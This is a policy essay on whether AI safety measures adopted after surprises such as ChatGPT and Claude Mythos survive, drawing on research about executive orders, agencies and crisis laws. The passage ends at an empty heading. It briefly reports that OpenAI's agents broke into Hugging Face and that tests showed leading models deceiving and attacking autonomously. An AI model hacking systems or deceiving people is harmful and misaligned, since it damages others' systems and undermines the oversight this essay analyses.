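On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the seven companies that had made promises there in July 2023, and Nvidia had joined a second group in September 2023. xAI, which had stayed out in 2023, was the only new signatory. Amazon and Microsoft, which were also among the original seven, did not sign.

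Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan. The companies will monitor what their models can do and how well they are aligned, and give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems. Outsiders will evaluate these controls, and an independent committee at board level will review internal progress reports. Set against the eight promises of July 2023, the plan looks like this:

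| Promise of July 2023 | Counterpart reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Internal and external testing for dangerous abilities | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment; independent audits |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | None; the June framework deals separately with government access |
| Protecting model weights | None |
| Outside reports of flaws | None |
| Marking AI content | None |
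| Public reports on new models | None; progress reports go to a board committee |
| Research on societal risks | None |
| AI for society's problems | None |
| None, though testing was to cover cyberattacks and self-replication | Controls to stop a company's own models from hacking |
| None | Independent committee at board level |

The new document is much narrower, but some of what it omits, such as the vague promise about society's problems, was never worth much. The loss of public reporting matters more. In 2023 the companies promised to publish the results of adversarial testing, among other things, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted at the time. A company may be franker in a report to a board committee than in a public one, but outsiders can't use that report to check whether the company kept its promises. The new document also omits the safeguards against insider threats that Akin Gump's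 *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) listed among the 2023 promises.

The two additions are sensible and rather overdue. The companies had promised in 2023 to test whether a model could copy itself or help with a cyberattack, but they only promised to stop their own models from breaking into other systems in 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before that attack. If the report is right, the promise to give oversight staff real power addresses a failure that had already happened.

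The commitment came with no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, the obvious agency to pursue a company that breaks its promise. The commission could still act, but companies may conclude that he doesn't want it to.

The two presidents also differed in what they wanted to follow the pledges. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it was preparing an executive order and would seek a bipartisan law, as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records. Trump still opposed federal legislation when the 2026 commitment came out. He instead planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre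 expansion* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the commitment a start and said it would not be the only thing the companies did.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a path towards self-regulation but said it left questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. The 2023 record gives Pascal's view some support, since the companies averaged about half marks on their earlier promises and scored lowest in the areas that outsiders could see least.

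### Three states write the practices into law

State legislatures passed safety requirements that Congress had not. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish frameworks, but they have only 72 hours to report an incident and face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

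Safety frameworks are the policy most clearly carried over from 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs voluntarily. Since January 2026, California can penalize a large developer that fails to publish a framework or doesn't follow the one it has published. The state's law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden's 2023 executive order used.

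SB 53 requires companies to have a policy but lets them decide how strict it is. In February 2026, nearly two months after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause, and the law did not prevent this. But a company can no longer weaken its framework quietly, because SB 53 requires it to publish any major change with its reasons. The Illinois audits should help with another weakness of the 2023 promises, which was that outsiders had to trust the companies' own documents.

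The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte drew up in July with Democratic support, would go further and create federal oversight of frontier AI. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), large developers would have to undergo annual independent audits and publish frameworks that meet minimum requirements. The frameworks would also have to cover developers' internal use of models, where the Hugging Face attack began. By the end of September, Congress was at an impasse.

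### Federal attempts to override the states

Trump and his allies in Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI, so far without much success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Commerce Department to list overly burdensome state laws and raising the possibility of using federal funds as leverage against the states that had them. But an executive order can't repeal a state law; only Congress or a court can override one. The threat to its funding had evidently not deterred New York, which was opening registration for developers in November 2026.

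OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what Congress should do about the state laws. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wants California, New York and Illinois to converge on similar laws, and Congress to then adopt the result as a single national standard. Anthropic said in August that Congress should leave the state laws alone unless it passed something at least as strong. The states are already working together to some degree. In September, the sponsors of their laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

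There is a reasonable case for one national rule, because three sets of deadlines for the same incident are a nuisance and models are used across state borders. But if Congress overrode the state laws first and then failed to agree on a replacement, no American law would require developers to publish a safety framework, and the public would have to rely on promises that nobody enforces.

### Whether old ideas or a new shock brought the measures back

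On one reading, the ideas and expertise of 2023 survived, and officials used them when they needed them. When Mythos caused alarm in April 2026, the Commerce Department already had a testing centre, experience of examining unreleased models, and agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It signed agreements with three more companies within about a month. A government starting from nothing would have taken longer. Britain's institute, another product of 2023, added to the concern that summer with test results on deception and autonomous attacks by leading models.

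The other reading is that this expertise would have stayed in a small office if a new model had not frightened people. This better explains the timing of the federal measures, since the administration was still removing rules and attacking state laws through the end of 2025. It also explains their content. The June order covers hacking, the danger Mythos was known for, and the September commitment covers models that hack on their own, the danger that arose in the summer. Biological weapons were equally prominent in Biden's order, and if Trump's officials had simply revived the 2023 programme, biology should have returned too. The NSA also knew a great deal about hacking long before ChatGPT, so it could probably have run the June order's benchmark even if nobody had founded an AI safety institute.

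The states are the best test of the two readings because two of them acted months before Anthropic announced Mythos. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December. The alarm of 2026 can't explain those laws, and they contain the practices and even the compute threshold of 2023. So the first reading is right about the states, and about how quickly the Commerce Department could expand its testing. The second is more convincing for the White House, because Trump had the same testers and arguments available throughout 2025 but didn't ask for early access to models until one of them had caused alarm.

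## Why policy made in a moment of surprise might not last

Biden signed his AI order eleven months after ChatGPT came out, and Trump signed his within two months of the announcement of Claude Mythos. Political scientists have some good reasons to expect that measures adopted so soon after a surprise won't last. Put together, these reasons make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A surprise draws attention to a problem, and the attention soon fades.
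2. Politicians in a hurry choose instruments that are quick to adopt, and these are also quick to undo.
3. Measures adopted this way have few beneficiaries who will defend them.
4. Therefore they are more likely to be reversed than other measures.

A list of hurried measures that failed can't prove that policy made in a moment of surprise is less likely to last than policy made in calm years, because governments also discard many measures that their predecessors adopted in calm years. The premises also point to different causes. If hurried policies are short-lived mainly because they are executive orders, surprise matters only because it leads politicians to use such orders, and one signed in a calm year would be just as easy to revoke.

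### Attention that comes and goes

The first premise comes mainly from two writers. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He found that problems, proposals and political opportunities mostly develop separately. Officials may worry about a problem for years without having a solution, while a specialist elsewhere has a proposal that nobody wants. Change becomes possible when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide for a short period, which Kingdon calls a *policy window*. The window closes when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, when the event that opened it drops out of the news, or when the people in office change.

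The economist Anthony Downs described the public's side of this in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages. At first only experts know about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident the problem can be solved quickly. Next, people realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the present arrangements. Interest then declines, and finally the issue gets little attention, with occasional revivals. Downs thought the cycle was most likely when the problem did not hurt most people directly and soon stopped being exciting.

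Neither writer was mainly explaining why measures end. Fading attention is a weaker reason to expect reversal than it seems, because repeal also takes time and political will. If nobody is paying attention to a law, its opponents may struggle to get a repeal onto the agenda.

Downs observed that the institutions created while people cared about a problem almost always persist afterwards. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed this point in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), arguing that policy stays stable for long periods and then changes in bursts, and that a burst of attention can leave behind institutions that shape policy for decades. One of their main cases is civilian nuclear power. Enthusiasm after the Second World War produced a dedicated federal commission and a powerful committee in Congress, which promoted the industry long after the public had lost interest.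 They lasted until the 1970s, when a new burst of hostile attention helped to end them.

Continued attention can also endanger a policy. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied the survival of British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that ministers make their mark by ending agencies that earlier ministers created. High media attention to an agency strengthened this effect. Whether the agency met its performance targets made no measurable difference. A minister gains more from abolishing a famous agency than an obscure one, so a measure that became well known during a scare could be in more danger from the next government than a lesser-known one. This supports the conclusion of the fragility argument but undermines its first premise, since the measure is in danger because people still remember it.

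### Quick to adopt, quick to undo

A president can issue an executive order alone, and a successor can revoke it the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of an April 1992 order by President George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, the younger Bush reversed Clinton's in February 2001, and Obama reversed Bush's in January 2009. Each reversal came within about a month of the White House changing parties. None of these orders followed any great surprise, which suggests that setting a policy by executive order is enough to make it unstable.

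Haste does not always lead to a weak legal instrument. Legal scholars have often complained about hasty statutes passed after financial crises. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) describes one group who believe that voters' temporary outrage after a crash forces lawmakers to act too fast and pass ill-conceived "bubble laws". If Congress agrees, it can pass a long statute in weeks. Presidents tend to act alone when Congress doesn't agree, and a policy without a majority in Congress is politically weak anyway. Some of the fragility attributed to executive orders may therefore come from the disagreement that made an order necessary.

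An executive order can also have effects that outlast it. After police in Ferguson, Missouri, used military equipment against protesters in 2014, Obama signed an order recalling some kinds of surplus equipment from local forces, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this had no practical effect on what the police received. Lowande and Poznansky's *Executive Action that Lasts* explains why. Police departments had returned the recalled equipment within six months, and the Pentagon had destroyed much of it because storage was expensive and the army couldn't use it.

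The recall is a very good example of hurried policy. Obama made it by executive order after a shock, and the next president revoked it. It still achieved most of what Obama wanted because he had ordered people to move physical objects once. An order that tells agencies to do something every year lacks this protection against being revoked.

### Who will defend the measure

The third premise comes closest to the work of Eric Patashnik, whose *Reforms at Risk* (2008) followed major American reforms for years after their enactment. He studied reforms that benefit the general public at the expense of organised groups, and found that passing the law was often only the start of the struggle. A reform lasts if it breaks up the old arrangements and gives people reasons to invest in the new ones.

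Two of his cases turned out very differently. In the Tax Reform Act of 1986, Congress closed many loopholes and cut the top income tax rate from 50 to 28 percent. But the committees that had granted the old tax breaks kept their power, and the groups that lost those breaks still had lobbyists. By 1993 the top rate had risen to 39.6 percent, and Congress had begun adding new breaks. Airline deregulation, which Congress passed in 1978, changed its industry much more. It abolished the board that had set fares and routes, while airlines rebuilt their networks and new companies entered the market. Restoring the old system would have meant recreating the board and fighting companies that could not have existed under that system.

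Neither reform followed a sudden shock, so policies made without one can also lack defenders. A crisis law can create defenders if it funds a new profession or makes companies buy equipment they won't want to write off.

Scheffler (2024) finds a related problem in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health law. The law is still in force, but Congress or the courts have repealed or scaled back several of its most consequential provisions, some of which never took effect. He attributes this partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which what helps a law pass can leave it less secure afterwards. For example, Congress made a tax on expensive employer health plans easier to accept in 2010 by setting its start date years away. It then postponed the tax twice and repealed it in 2019, before anyone had paid it. By then the tax had many opponents, and no one was benefiting from it.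 The health law took more than a year to pass, so lawmakers make such bargains even when they act carefully.

Supporters of weak interests have a good reply to the third premise. Small groups with a lot at stake, such as banks or airlines, usually organise better than millions of people who would each gain a little. A policy window may be the only time the larger group can win. In that case, the realistic alternative to a poorly defended law is no law, so passing one that lasts only four years still achieves something.

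A policy win can also change who has power later. *Persistent Unilateral Action* models this process formally. A group too weak to get a law through Congress may depend on a sympathetic president to act alone. If the action strengthens the group, or weakens its opponents' reasons to resist, a later president may find it harder to reverse. Even an executive order can last this way, but it has to survive long enough for its beneficiaries to grow stronger. An order that the next president revokes after fifteen months has had little time to strengthen them.

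### Romano and Coffee on laws made after financial crises

The law professors Roberta Romano of Yale and John Coffee of Columbia disagree sharply about whether legislators should act in a crisis. They agree that major financial laws usually come after a crash, but they worry about opposite things.

Romano (2014), in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, calls her account an "Iron Law" with four parts:

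- Congress passes major financial laws in a crisis, when it knows little about what went wrong.
- It therefore takes solutions off the shelf, and they often fit the problem badly.
- The laws are bound to have flaws, because financial markets keep changing in ways nobody can predict.
- The flaws are then very hard to fix, because the American system of checks and balances favours whatever is already law.

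On this account, regulation mostly grows. Romano's first two points resemble the fragility argument, but her fourth contradicts its conclusion, because she thinks hasty laws last too long.

Her main remedy is the sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) describes her proposal to combine such clauses with a dedicated review process, so that legislators can look again once they know more. To repeal a bad law that has no expiry date, critics need a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature. A sunset clause shifts that burden to the law's supporters, who need the same approval to renew it.

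Coffee replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), named after the statute Congress passed in response to the 2008 crash. He argued that investors and taxpayers are numerous and badly organised, while the financial industry is well organised and never stops lobbying. Only a crash makes the public angry enough to overcome that advantage. Once the anger fades, the industry gets exemptions, delays the detailed rules and presses Congress to limit the regulators' budgets. Coffee called this rise and fall in the strength of regulation a "regulatory sine curve".

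From Coffee's perspective, the problem with a sunset clause is that it would guarantee a second vote several years later, when the industry's lobbyists would still be following the bill closely and most voters would have forgotten it. Romano could answer that legislators would also have better evidence by then. Both points would probably be true, and the result would depend on how much weight legislators gave to evidence from an industry with money at stake.

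Some later evidence supports Coffee. In *Regulating in the Light*, Taub (2014) complained that reform was still very slow more than six years after the 2008 crisis began. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced the Dodd-Frank Act's strictest rules from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve partly blamed lighter supervision in its own review. But as Romano would have predicted, Congress never repealed the whole act.

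The two accounts are more compatible than the tone of the debate suggests, because a statute can stay on the books for decades while legislators and regulators steadily weaken parts of it. The disagreement is over how to judge the weakening. If Congress exempts small companies from an expensive audit, Romano can call it an overdue correction and Coffee can call it the sine curve turning down. Which of them is right depends on what the audit cost and how much fraud it prevented, not on the act's age or the mood in which Congress passed it.

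### How long orders, agencies and programs last

Several researchers have measured how long different government measures last. Most use survival analysis, which medical researchers also use to compare how long groups of patients live. The method accounts for agencies and orders that are still in place when the data end, whose full lifespan is not yet known.

The main study of why executive orders are revoked is Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017). It examined revocations between 1937 and 2013 and found support for a theory that an order's survival depends on both the order itself and later political conditions. Under this theory, for example, an order is more likely to be revoked when a president with different views takes office, or when the president who signed it faced little opposition in Congress and had no need to be moderate.

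Lowande and Poznansky corrected and extended the data, and the results became less clear. Their version has about 6,500 orders, roughly a quarter of which presidents had revoked. One order by Reagan in 1986 revoked more than 360 others, nearly all of them obsolete, and accounted for 23 percent of the revocations in Thrower's data. When Lowande and Poznansky changed the control variables, many of the estimated effects shrank or changed direction. The effect of disagreement between the two presidents was the most robust.

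By a simpler measure, presidents revoked an average of 11 percent of orders during the next full presidential term. The chance of revocation was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party, which is a large increase relative to 11 percent but still leaves most orders in place. Over the long run, presidents revoked 21 percent of orders that moved, released or assigned government property or staff, compared with 30 percent of the rest.

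Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* finds a smaller effect from a change of party, with an average annual reversal rate of 7.8 percent after a change and 7.1 percent when the same party stayed in power. This is probably because most orders are routine. A new president has no reason to revoke an opponent's instructions on federal pay scales, and an average that includes thousands of such orders can hide how often the few contested ones are reversed.

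The number of orders that new presidents revoke has also varied widely. In their first years, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Obama revoked nine of Bush's and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's, according to *Between Two Fires*, a later paper on the same subject. The document that ended Biden's AI order revoked more than 70 orders and memoranda. Estimates based on earlier presidents may therefore understate the chance that an order signed now will be revoked.

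Government agencies are less permanent than their reputation suggests. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) tracked 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, the government had terminated 251 of them, or 59 percent (Lewis gives 62). Lewis counted an agency as terminated only if it disappeared completely or got a new name, a new location and a new function. Herbert Kaufman had earlier counted only 27 terminations by comparing the agencies that existed in 1923 with those of 1973, but his method missed every agency created and terminated between those years.

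Lewis estimated each agency's *hazard rate*, the chance that it would end in a given year if it had lasted until then. Having a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created raised this rate by about 67 percent. For example, an agency with a 5 percent yearly risk under a president of the same party would have about a 19 percent chance of ending within four years. Under a president of a different party, the yearly risk would be roughly 8.4 percent and the four-year risk about 29 percent. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, which is decent support for the second premise.

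An agency's risk of being terminated was greatest when one party had controlled both Congress and the White House when the agency was created and the other party later controlled both. Lewis puts the combined increase in the hazard at 236 percent, but he seems to have added the separate percentages. Effects in this kind of model multiply, so his coefficients imply a hazard nearly five times as high. A new emergency can also end agencies created in an earlier one. Lewis found that the termination rate was roughly two and a half times as high in wartime, because presidents reorganise the government to fight.

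Even so, a hostile government usually leaves most agencies alone. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) suggests that politicians have reason to hesitate before closing an agency, because the closure is hard to undo and a replacement is expensive. They have much less reason to hesitate over revoking an order.

The standard study of federal programs, *After Enactment* (2010) by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, tracked every federal domestic program established between 1971 and 2003. Programs were more likely to shrink or end as the party balance in Congress moved away from what it had been when they were created. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik summarised the study's estimate for a program's first decade as a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of "mutating or dying". Over ten years, that compounds to a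 chance of between 34 and 40 percent.

An executive order is therefore most at risk when the presidency changes party, a program when Congress does, and an agency when both change together. In each case, some of the risk comes from elections and would exist even if the measure had taken ten years to prepare. These studies' numbers support the parts of the fragility argument about instruments and opponents. But none of the researchers recorded whether officials had acted after a surprise, so the numbers can't show whether surprise itself adds risk.

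### Two American laws made after shocks

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the USA PATRIOT Act are useful tests of whether hasty policy lasts, because Congress clearly passed both in a hurry. Both are statutes, so they show what happens when policy is made quickly but has the force of law.

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and the telephone company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud on 25 June 2002. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act five weeks later. Only three members of the House and no senators had voted against it. The law created a board to oversee auditors, made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, and required companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an outside auditor check the assessment.

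In a well-known 2005 article, Romano argued that much of the law consisted of old proposals that had little to do with Enron. The government also underestimated the cost. The Securities and Exchange Commission expected the rule on internal controls to cost companies an average of about $91,000 a year, but a survey of larger companies put the first-year cost at more than $4 million.

Later changes weakened the rules, but only to a limited extent. The commission repeatedly delayed the outside audit of controls for small companies, and Congress permanently exempted most of them in 2010. In 2012 Congress also exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years. The Supreme Court changed the rules for removing audit board members in 2010 but left the board in place. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the board and give its work to the commission, but the provision was dropped from the bill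 in the Senate.

Attention to Enron faded long ago, so it can't explain why the law survived. Repeal would have required a new act of Congress. Large companies had already paid for the expensive first year, and accounting firms earned fees from the audits, so the law had defenders, or at least people with little reason to attack it, much as Patashnik would expect. Small companies, which had the highest costs relative to their size, got most of the exemptions.

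Congress acted almost as fast after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bush signed the PATRIOT Act 45 days later. It widened the government's powers to collect information about suspects. Because some members were uneasy, Congress set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005.

The Patriot Act's sunset clause was close to what Romano recommends for financial laws, and it did produce a second debate. But in March 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent and set a new expiry date for the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and court orders for business records. A sunset clause keeps a measure in force until the review, which gives the people using it time to build a case for keeping it. By 2006 the FBI had been using the powers for more than four years and could tell Congress what it would lose.

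Congress kept extending the remaining two provisions, along with a third from 2004. The debate changed in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former government contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was using the business-records provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The provisions lapsed on 1 June 2015. The next day Congress restored them but ended the bulk collection. They expired again on 15 March 2020, when only the House had passed an extension. The Senate passed a different version in May, but President Trump then threatened a veto, and the extension never became law.

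The PATRIOT Act allows an unusually direct comparison of permanent and temporary provisions, because the same shock produced both. All of the provisions that lapsed in 2020 had expiry dates. Legislators had put those dates on the powers they trusted least, so the dates were not the only difference between these provisions and the permanent ones. But both chambers voted during 2020 to keep the powers in some form, and a permanent provision would have stayed in force when they failed to agree on the details.

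## Whether the 2023 record shows that surprise made policy fragile

As with the PATRIOT Act, a single shock produced measures of different legal strength. Within about a year of ChatGPT's release, governments and companies acted on AI through six kinds of instrument. If surprise makes policy fragile, most of those measures should have ended or weakened by now, and they should have done worse than AI measures adopted in calmer circumstances.

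| Instrument | 2023 measure | End of 2025 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Survived | Survived |
| Administrative rules | China's interim measures | Survived | Survived |
| Executive order | Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Revoked, then partly adopted again |
| Agency | UK AI Safety Institute | Renamed | Renamed |
| Agency | US AI Safety Institute | Renamed | Renamed, with public reporting diluted |
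| Voluntary commitment | White House commitments | Partly unimplemented | Partly unimplemented |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies' own safety policies | Diluted | Diluted further |
| Declaration | G7 code of conduct | Survived | Survived |
| Declaration | Bletchley statement on safety testing | Survived | Survived |
| Declaration | Bletchley Declaration | Diluted | Diluted |

The first row covers only the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, which negotiators wrote after ChatGPT's release. The Act's older rules for high-risk uses belong in the lower rows, with the measures written in calmer conditions.

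Two of the 2025 labels are borderline. Anthropic still promised then to pause if its safeguards fell behind, so a lenient judge could say the companies' policies had survived. The G7 code kept its text and gained a reporting scheme but lost most of its political backing, so a strict judge could call it diluted. Changing either label would move the total by one.

### Counting the survivors

| Instrument | "Survived" only, both dates | Renamed bodies included, end of 2025 | Renamed bodies included, December 2026 |
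|---|---|---|---|
| Statute or administrative rules | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Executive order | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Agency | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 or 2 of 2 |
| Voluntary commitment | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Declaration | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Total | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 or 6 of 10 |

There is a good case for counting the renamed bodies, since both still test advanced models. But by December 2026 the American centre had apparently stopped publishing its findings on leading American models. If that counts as dilution, the total falls from six to five. Giving full credit for the partial return of Biden's order would instead raise the total to seven.

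So four to seven of the ten measures had survived in December 2026, depending on the counting rules. Adding two smaller items from 2023 would barely change the balance, because the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley survived and OpenAI broke its promise of computing power for safety research.

This count overstates how well declarations lasted, because a declaration survives if governments keep doing a little of what it describes, whereas an agency needs staff, money and access to models every year. The count also weights all ten measures equally, although the loss of the reporting duty Biden imposed surely mattered more than the survival of the G7 code.

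### AI measures with calmer origins

Four out of ten of the 2023 measures survived, but that rate is evidence about the effect of surprise only when compared with the rate for AI measures adopted in calm years. If 80 percent of those last, the 2023 measures did badly, but if only 20 percent do, surprise seems to have done no harm and may even have helped.

Five other AI measures can serve as a rough comparison:

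| Measure | Instrument | End of 2025 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Statute | Survived | Survived |
| December 2020 order on federal AI use | Executive order | Survived | Survived |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, 2022 | Bill | Never adopted | Never adopted |
| EU high-risk rules, proposed in 2021 | Statute | Survived, not yet applying | Diluted |
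| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Regulation | Left unimplemented | Revoked, with a partial replacement |

Congress passed the first of these as part of a defence bill, over a veto by President Trump that was unrelated to AI. The act mainly coordinates federal research and requires almost nothing of companies.

Trump signed the second order a month after losing the 2020 election. It told agencies to list the AI systems they use. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a study centred on North Carolina's AI policy, point out that these inventories have lasted through every change of administration since. But adopting requirements calmly, before ChatGPT, did not guarantee that agencies would carry them out. The same paper cites a review of 45 federal AI requirements from that period that could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent.

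The Canadian bill died on 6 January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued (DLA Piper, *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again*, 2025). Prorogation ends a session and kills every unfinished bill. The legal news site Mondaq reports that bills on cybersecurity and online harms died too, so the AI bill's failure is poor evidence about Canadian views on AI.

Commerce issued the chip rule five days before Biden left office, hurried by an election. Companies had to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days before that date Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to rescind it. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that ignoring the rule carried some risk, since the government has five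 years to bring a case. "Left unimplemented" is therefore the right label for 2025. Commerce formally repealed the rule in November 2026, according to Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

Leaving out the Canadian bill, three of the four adopted measures had survived at the end of 2025, compared with four of the ten from 2023. That looks like support for the fragility argument. But by December 2026 only two of the four had survived, and if the renamed institutes count, five or six of the ten had. On the later date the 2023 measures therefore look at least as durable as the calmer ones. (Crediting the partial return of Biden's order would help the 2023 total, but the chip rule's partial replacement would then deserve the same credit.)

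Even the wider gap of 2025 could easily be due to chance. Seven of the 14 adopted measures had survived by then. If those seven had been picked at random, the comparison group would have included at least three of them 28 percent of the time.

The two groups also differ in age. At the end of 2025, the two American measures from 2020 were about five years old, and the chip rule was less than a year old. And people listing old policies tend to think of the ones that are still around, which makes the calmer group look more durable than it is.

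The Canadian bill illustrates a deeper problem with survival rates, which is that a slow process gets rid of many weak proposals before anyone adopts them. Kraus mentions another example, the EU's AI liability directive, which the European Commission proposed two months before ChatGPT's release and withdrew in 2025. A surprise can push proposals like these into law. Some will then fail, which lowers the survival rate, but more policy may still remain than if nobody had been surprised. Adding these two failures to the comparison group would be wrong without also adding the failed ideas of 2023, such as the six-month pause, and nobody has a full list of either kind of failure.

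### Form of instrument

The simplest rival explanation is that orders and promises are easier to undo than laws. This has some initial support, because both binding sets of rules from 2023 survived and the only executive order did not.

Form does not fully explain which policies lasted, though. Trump's 2020 policy and Biden's 2023 policy were both executive orders, but Trump's lasted and Biden's was revoked within 15 months. Taken alone, this pair is the best evidence in the sample that surprise does harm, but the orders also differed in other ways. Biden had little reason to revoke an instruction to compile inventories, and when Trump returned to office, the order was his own. Congress had also written the inventory requirement into the Advancing American AI Act in December 2022, so by then it no longer depended on an order.

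The EU's rules for general-purpose models are the best case for separating the effect of legal form from that of surprise. The EU wrote them in a hurry but gave them a strong legal form, and they took effect on time, so hurry alone was evidently not enough to make them fail.

A strong legal form isn't enough either, since legislators postponed the high-risk rules in the same statute. Colorado's legislature went further. It passed a broad AI law in May 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. Gaikwad and colleagues note that the replacement still gives consumers notice, correction and human review, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

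### Change of governing party

Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute in November 2023, and in both countries a different party later took power. Labour continued the British institute's main work. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office and later gave the American institute a new statement of purpose. A change of party therefore endangers a policy mainly when the new government dislikes it.

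The chip rule came more than two years after ChatGPT, so surprise does not explain why the new administration stopped enforcing it within four months. An opponent with the power to act alone could end a measure whether or not surprise had produced it.

Leicht suggests in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that AI safety was so vulnerable in Washington because it was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", while few Democrats campaigned on it or defended it after they lost. He connects this to how advocates worked in 2023, when politicians knew that they understood little about AI, so experts who could explain it also got a hearing for their policy ideas. This approach was quick, but it didn't win the policies a party that would fight for them.

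If he is right, surprise and party overlap as explanations, because surprise let measures through before any party had claimed them. However, his main example is Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who founded the institute and hosted the Bletchley summit. That example works against the argument, because the institute's main work survived a change of governing party.

Party affiliation also can't explain the 2026 measures. The president who signed the June order on early access to models had himself revoked Biden's order. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treats the June order as a sharp turn by the same administration.

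### Cost to industry

Among the policies adopted in 2023, cost to companies is a poor guide to which ones survived. Biden's reporting duty would have taken each developer a few hundred hours a year, and it did not survive. The EU's rules did, even though they expose many of the same companies to fines of up to 3 percent of turnover.

Colorado is a better case for it. The law concerned AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, an older concern than chatbots, and legislators passed it after the surprise window had closed. It was a statute, and Democrats held the governorship and both chambers from its passage to its replacement. Business complaints about compliance are therefore the most likely cause of its replacement. By 2025 Governor Jared Polis, who signed the law, publicly supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules, as Kraus notes.

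Companies seem to have more influence before a measure is adopted than afterwards. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump called off the order's signing, planned for May 2026, after several prominent technology executives objected. The version he signed in June was narrower. Similarly, Kraus connects France's turn in 2023 against binding rules for general-purpose models with Mistral, a French AI start-up that raised €105 million that June. One of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that high compliance costs could kill the company.

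Investors were putting large sums into companies like Mistral partly because of ChatGPT. The surprise that frightened politicians also created rich new companies with reasons to resist regulation, and it made governments want such companies of their own. Surprise can therefore weaken policy even when attention doesn't fade and the drafting is careful. This effect should mostly make measures softer from the start, which fits the EU deal of December 2023.

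### Competition with China

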